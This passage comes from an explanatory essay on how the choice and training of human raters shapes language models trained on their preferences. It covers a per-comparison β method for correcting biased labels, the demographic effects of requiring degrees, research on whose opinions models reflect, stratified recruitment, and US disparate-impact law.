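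To test the method, they built preference data in which the biased answer won three times out of four. In the larger of their two datasets, a model trained with β fixed at 1 gave the unbiased answer to 1.8% of the test questions, down from 42.4% before this training. A model trained with a separate β for each comparison did so for 67.6%. The method can overcome a biased majority because one unbiased choice outweighs three biased ones if its β is more than three times theirs.

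The labels were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how the method would handle the mixture of biases, fatigue and honest disagreement in real ratings. Horter and colleagues also helped the judging model by using 20 labelled examples of each bias to find cases where its scores pointed the wrong way, and reversing them. The trained model improved by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judging model recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four it recognised less than 55% of the time.

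A judge that recognises most biased answers could also choose the better answer itself. The main comparisons are with fixed and random values of β, so they don't show how much the human choices added. The method may be more useful where people have knowledge the judge lacks, but the judge might then label their informed answers as biased.

### Training the raters a developer already has

Instead of selecting different raters, a developer can train raters to judge differently. The developer first writes down the standard, including when to call a tie and how to treat an answer that is polite but wrong. Raters then practise on items with explained answers and take a test on new items. The test should come after the practice, since a rater who fails before practising may not have known the rules.

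In the earlier illustration, hiring the top third on a test raised average accuracy by about 5.5 percentage points. A course that raised everyone's accuracy by that much would avoid turning away two thirds of the applicants. Whether a course can do this depends on why people make mistakes. An hour of instruction could correct a rater who misunderstood what "helpful" means, but it couldn't teach a layperson to recognise an unusual drug interaction.

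Training can also produce agreement without accuracy. If the trainer believes longer answers are better, the raters may learn to choose them, and their agreement and self-consistency will both rise. The final test therefore needs answers that someone other than the trainer has checked. For matters of taste, where no such answers exist, a developer can still ask raters to explain their choices to check whether they understood the written standard.

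## Whose judgments a degree requirement excludes

A developer could use either a test or a degree requirement to hire equally accurate raters, but the two methods could select different people. This hardly matters for questions with a correct answer, but when the questions involve taste or values, who is hired determines which preferences the model learns.

### Who leaves the pool

In the US Census Bureau's Current Population Survey for 2021, 37.9% of adults aged 25 and over had at least a bachelor's degree. The share was 61.0% among Asian adults, 41.9% among non-Hispanic White adults, 28.1% among Black adults and 20.6% among Hispanic adults. The national share had risen by about 0.75 percentage points a year over the previous decade, so today's figures are probably somewhat higher.

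The table applies those rates to 1,000 people in roughly the proportions of the US adult population, leaving out smaller groups.

| Group | Raters before | Raters with a degree | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 640 | 268 | 64% | 71% |
| Hispanic | 170 | 35 | 17% | 9% |
| Black | 125 | 35 | 12.5% | 9% |
| Asian | 65 | 40 | 6.5% | 11% |

The requirement removes 622 of the 1,000 people and nearly halves the Hispanic share. It would also remove almost everyone under 21 and shift the pool toward states with more graduates and people with higher earnings, changes the table doesn't show. In 2021, about 47% of adults in Massachusetts had a bachelor's degree, compared with about 24% in West Virginia. Full-time workers with a bachelor's degree earned a median of $1,543 a week in 2024, compared with $930 for those with only a high school diploma, according to the Bureau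 of Labor Statistics.

A global degree requirement would exclude even more people in some countries. According to the OECD, about a quarter of Brazilians aged 25 to 34 have completed tertiary education, compared with nearly half across OECD countries.

A degree requirement would exclude a smaller share of raters than of the US population, because many people without degrees never joined rater pools. Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, count 334 college-educated raters and 155 others in POPQUORN's politeness data. The sample was therefore 68% college-educated, although it matched the US population on sex, age and race.

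### One comparison, three roles

Whether excluding people without degrees is a mistake depends on which of Coyne's three roles the raters have. They may extend the developer's judgments, supply evidence, or have the authority to settle a question. Suppose a 17-year-old asks a chatbot whether to train as an electrician or go to university. Reply A urges university, while Reply B presents both as good options and asks what the user enjoys.

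If raters extend the developer's judgments, they apply its policy. The policy might require the chatbot to set out the options without pushing the user towards one, in which case B is better. Anyone who understands the policy can do this work. Turning away a capable electrician wastes talent, but it doesn't deprive the electrician of a say in the policy, because raters in this role don't have one. Coyne accepts that a pool of these raters may resemble the developer's own staff.

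If raters supply evidence about facts, they might check A's claim that electricians earn less than graduates. A labour economist or an electrician would be useful for this, and a history graduate might know less than either. Coyne also draws on standpoint epistemology, the view that people's social position affects what they can know, to argue that people in a given situation can often foresee harms that outsiders miss. Someone who left school at 16 might notice that A never mentions student debt. For this purpose the pool needs variety, but it doesn't have to match the population exactly.

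Raters can also serve as a sample of what the public thinks of the two replies. A degree requirement leaves 62% of adults out of that sample, so the result will be wrong whenever those adults think differently from the rest.

Reasonable people disagree about whether a chatbot should steer teenagers towards university, and no fact settles the question. Raters with authority would decide it. Coyne argues that raters can have such authority only if they are a random or representative group and the developer agrees to be bound by their judgments. A pool of graduates fails the first condition, however accurate its members are on factual questions. To justify excluding people without degrees, a developer would have to explain why graduates are entitled to decide for them.

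Coyne concedes that developers seldom agree explicitly to be bound, so most raters today probably have no authority in this sense. The argument applies most clearly to a developer that claims to follow public input. If that developer then removes raters for disagreeing with its staff, it appears to share responsibility for the result while keeping control of it.

A single prompt can also raise more than one kind of question. Coyne gives the example of a chatbot asked who won the 2020 US presidential election. Who won is a matter of fact, but Coyne would have representatives of the public decide whether the chatbot should answer. Coyne therefore recommends dividing rating work into separate questions, each with its own raters. A developer could then have pharmacists check medication doses without requiring degrees from the people who judge offensiveness.

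### Do models end up closer to graduates?

The best-known evidence that feedback moves models towards educated people comes from Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from US opinion surveys to nine language models and compared the models' answers with those of 60 demographic groups. For a question with N ordered options, they measured alignment as

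1 − W/(N − 1),

where W is the least movement of probability, counted in steps between options, that would turn one set of answers into the other. A score of 1 means that the two sets are identical. The table gives the average scores for three OpenAI models. OpenAI had trained davinci only to predict text and the other two on human feedback.

| Survey respondents | davinci | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-003 |
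|---|---|---|---|
| Less than high school | 0.801 | 0.714 | 0.684 |
| High school graduate | 0.790 | 0.712 | 0.690 |
| College graduate | 0.780 | 0.713 | 0.710 |
| Postgraduate | 0.775 | 0.712 | 0.716 |

Davinci is more closely aligned with less educated people than with more educated people, and text-davinci-003 reverses this order. But text-davinci-003 is less aligned than davinci with every group, including postgraduates. The order reversed because alignment with educated people fell less than alignment with everyone else.

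Part of the fall occurs because text-davinci-003 gave one option a probability above 99% on most questions. Suppose 70% of a group answers yes to a yes-or-no question. A model that gives yes and no equal probability scores 0.8 with this group, while a model that always answers yes agrees with the majority but scores 0.7.

Certainty could also make a model look closer to one group than to another. Suppose a second group splits 60 to 40. The undecided model scores 0.9 with this group and 0.8 with the first, so it looks closer to the more divided group. The certain model scores 0.6 and 0.7, so it looks closer to the first group, which is more united. If graduates' answers are more united than other people's, some of the reversal in the table would appear even if raters' opinions had no influence on the model.

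Santurkar and colleagues note that the groups closest to OpenAI's models resemble the raters described in the InstructGPT paper, most of whom had degrees, but say they cannot infer who the actual raters were because OpenAI has not published the data or raters behind its production models. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) describes the finding as better alignment with the demographics of the "annotating group", which is easy to misread as proof that the raters caused the alignment. OpenAI's instructions to raters could also have caused it, as could a change in the underlying model, since text-davinci-003 was not simply davinci with feedback added. A model that AI21 Labs had tuned to follow instructions remained closer to people who hadn't finished high school (0.812) than to postgraduates (0.789).

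Other measurements have given different results. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven open reward models score the possible answers to survey questions, and found that the models aligned best with people from the American South with less formal education. The models did not rank education groups very consistently. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.42, compared with 0.91 for income groups. Elle also turned the scores into probabilities, so a model that scored every answer about the same would have nearly equal probabilities and appear closer to groups whose members disagreed with each other.

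Differences by education also look small in the five language models that *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) covers, including a version of Claude 3.5. Average alignment ranged from 82.3 to 84.0 out of 100 across education groups. It was highest for people with some college but no degree, while postgraduates averaged 83.4.

Brown and colleagues used rating tasks instead of surveys, comparing three language models' labels for texts with those of individual raters. The models agreed more with college-educated raters than with other raters about politeness, but less about offensiveness and, in one of two datasets, about toxicity. In the other toxicity dataset, education made no significant difference. The largest demographic differences were only a few percentage points, and disagreement among the raters predicted the models' agreement with them far better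 than demographics did.

All of this research compares finished models with groups of people. It doesn't support a general rule that models favour graduates, and it can't show what would happen if a developer changed its raters.

### Changing the opinions in the training data

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment to test whether the opinions in training data cause a model's answers to shift. They took questions from Santurkar and colleagues' survey dataset and kept 156 on which the most common answer among college graduates differed from the most common answer among people with a high school education or less. They built eleven training sets, raising the share of examples that gave one group's answer from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points, and used them to train three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. They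 did the same for political parties and religions.

They measured a model's agreement with the first group as

n₁/(n₁ + n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model gave each group's most common answer. If a model gave the graduates' answer to 70 questions, the other group's to 20 and neither to 10, its agreement with graduates would be 70/90, or 0.78.

The models' answers followed the mixture in the training data. On questions covered in training, when more than half the examples came from one group, agreement with that group exceeded its share of the examples. Answers to questions outside the training data also shifted, but the shift was smaller and levelled off when one group supplied more than about 70% of the examples. Models that reasoned before answering stayed close to the original mixture.

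Liu and colleagues also tried to undo the shift, using the opinions of political parties. Training on a balanced set of example answers removed an existing preference, but training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, which is closer to how developers use ratings, left much of it in place. A strong preference disappeared only when the new data contained a clear majority of opposing answers. Adding a balanced group of raters later might therefore not reverse the effects of an unbalanced one.

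*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) reports that training models on one side's answers to political or religious survey questions made their default answers one-sided and made them less able to adopt another perspective on request. Further training restored this ability but left the default answers about 90% one-sided.

These experiments show that opinions in training data can influence a model, but they probably overstate the effect of a degree requirement. Liu and colleagues used a group's most common answer for every example from that group, so their all-graduate data had none of the disagreement found among real graduates. Raters also usually compare replies rather than answer survey questions. None of this research tested the requirement directly by training otherwise identical models on comparisons by raters with and without degrees.

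Suppose people disagree within each group, with 60% of graduates and 40% of other people preferring reply A to reply B. The last column gives the score gap that a reward model would learn, calculated with the formula from the first section.

| Pool | Graduates | Raters who prefer A | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative of US adults | 38% | 47.6% | −0.10 |
| Similar to POPQUORN | 67% | 53.4% | 0.14 |
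| Degree required | 100% | 60.0% | 0.41 |

A representative pool narrowly favours B, but the other two favour A. The groups in this example differ by 20 points, which may be unusually large. Liu and colleagues kept 156 of the nearly 1,500 questions in a dataset, which suggests that graduates and less educated people usually share the same most common answer.

### Unrepresentative pools and noisy ratings

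A developer might reply that pools without a degree requirement aren't representative either, and the table supports this. A pool like POPQUORN's is already almost halfway from 47.6% to 60%, so dropping a degree requirement would not be enough to make a pool representative.

A developer can correct an unbalanced pool by weighting ratings only if the pool contains some members of each group, so a degree requirement makes this correction impossible. If 67% of the pool were graduates, the developer could give each graduate's rating a weight of 0.57 (38/67) and everyone else's a weight of 1.88 (62/33). The weighted result would match that of a representative pool, provided that the raters without degrees resemble other people without degrees. It would be less precise, however, because unequal weights mean that 300 raters give about as much information as 217 equally weighted ones.

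Another reply is that careless ratings harm all users, including those without degrees, so everyone benefits from a more reliable pool. Suppose 10% of graduates' choices and 20% of other people's are coin tosses. In a representative pool, the share preferring A rises from 47.6% to 48.5%, because the noise weakens the larger group's preference. In a pool of graduates, it would be 59%. The noise therefore distorts the result by about 1 percentage point, while excluding people without degrees distorts it by more than 11. Nearly half of the choices made by people without degrees would have to be random before a majority of choices in the representative pool favoured A.

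The reply is stronger when the groups agree. If 60% of both groups prefer A, then with the same noise as before, the representative pool reports 58.4% and the graduates report 59%. Excluding people without degrees therefore makes the result only 0.6 points more accurate. The developer could get a similar improvement by using repeated items to find careless raters, whatever their education.

### Testing within each group

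Stratified recruitment combines competence checks with a broad pool. The developer divides applicants into groups, such as people with and without degrees, and sets a target number for each. All applicants take the same test, and the developer hires the top scorers in each group.

This costs little under the assumptions of the previous section, where hiring the top third of all applicants on a test raised average reliability by 0.55 standard deviations. If the developer instead hires the top third of each group, the gain is

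0.49 × 0.98 × 1.09 = 0.52.

Here 0.49 is the effect of test scores on reliability among people with the same education, 0.98 is the spread of scores within each education group, and 1.09 is how far the top third of scorers in each group average above the group's mean, in units of that spread. Keeping the original balance of education therefore lowers the gain by 0.03 standard deviations, but the gain is still more than twice that from a degree requirement.

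Google researchers used a similar approach with other groups in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022). They recruited raters aged 18 to 35 in the United States through an outside company. Candidates had to score at least 75% on a 50-question screening test, which explained the answers they got wrong. The company then placed each of the best candidates in one of three pools: those who identified as African American, as LGBTQ, or as neither. The researchers left ambiguous comments about these identities out of the test, because including them would have meant deciding in advance which group was right.

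Each pool gave five ratings to each of 25,500 online comments. The average differences between pools were small. The third pool's odds of giving a harsher toxicity rating were about 4% lower than the LGBTQ pool's and did not differ significantly from the African American pool's. Yet on about 12% of comments, the average toxicity rating from each identity-based pool differed from the third pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. Of these comments, 71% mentioned one of the identities, compared with about half of the comments on which the averages matched.

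Some of these differences are due to chance. If individual ratings of a comment have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, two groups of five people drawn from the same pool would differ by at least one point about 5% of the time. Comments about identity may also divide people within every pool. Comparing two random halves of the same pool would show how much of the 12% reflects identity. The study still shows that a developer can apply a common test without using contested answers to decide who passes.

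Stratified recruitment doesn't make volunteers a random sample. People who seek online rating work may differ from others with the same schooling, and the screening test may select those who think most like its designers. A developer that needs raters who represent the public would have to invite people at random and pay enough for most of them to accept.

Asking a language model to simulate the missing raters is cheaper but unreliable. In *Population Fidelity*, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) gave models profiles that included country, age, sex and education, and asked them to answer four World Values Survey questions. The models included GPT-5.6 Terra and versions of Gemma 4. The median accuracy was 0.83 out of 1, but giving every group the overall average answer did at least as well in 157 of 164 tests. The researchers also checked whether the groups that differed most in the survey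 differed most in the models' answers. The median score was 0.06, where 1 would mean a perfect match. A simulated rater without a degree may therefore give an average answer, or differ from graduates in ways that real people without degrees don't.

### Employment law

In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that an employer can't use a requirement that disproportionately excludes Black applicants unless it is related to the job, even if the employer didn't intend to discriminate. Duke Power, a North Carolina company, had required a high school diploma for its better-paid jobs. In the 1960 census, 34% of White men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. Employees without diplomas who already held those jobs did them well. Congress wrote the Court's principle, known as disparate impact, into the Civil Rights Act in 1991.

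In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The order did not repeal Title VII, so workers can still bring their own lawsuits. But Title VII covers employees and job applicants, and many raters are independent contractors. Courts decide who counts as an employee partly by how much control the company has over the work, whatever the contract calls the worker. Another federal law, Section 1981, does cover contractors, but it prohibits only intentional racial discrimination. Neither law would normally protect a Brazilian freelancer working from Brazil. A developer that employs its raters in the United States could probably defend requiring a chemistry degree to check chemistry answers, but it would struggle to show that judging the tone of an email requires a degree.
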